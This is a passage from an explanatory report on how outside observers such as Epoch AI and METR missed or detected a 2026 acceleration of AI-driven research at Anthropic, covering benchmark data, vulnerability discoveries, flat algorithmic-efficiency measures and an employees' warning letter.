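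Outsiders also missed a speed-up, or at least saw it late. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking still showed no recent acceleration in August 2026, ten months after the start of the speed-up that METR later found at Anthropic. Industry-wide scores can hide a change at one company, and the public data did not include Anthropic's unreleased models.

Evidence from outside the benchmarks was mixed in summer 2026. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for faster progress in public discoveries, reasoning that useful AI should speed them up. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities had increased sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Mathematics had probably sped up too, but METR found this harder to measure.

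The results were very different for work on making algorithms more efficient, which is much closer to what AI companies do. METR followed seven long-running measures, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware. None showed a clear acceleration. This puzzled METR, because agents had been good at optimisation in several experiments. One explanation it offered was that AI companies were making such discoveries faster but keeping them private. It also noted that at least some companies had limited how much their public models could help with this kind of research, which would hold back outsiders but not the companies' own staff.

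The employees' letter came while the public benchmarks still looked normal, about four months before METR's estimate. The signatories had not claimed that the pace had doubled, so nobody could have worked out the size of the speed-up from their warning. The letter could still have prompted outsiders to look at Anthropic's public scores separately from everyone else's. A commenter later found the change that way, using only released models.
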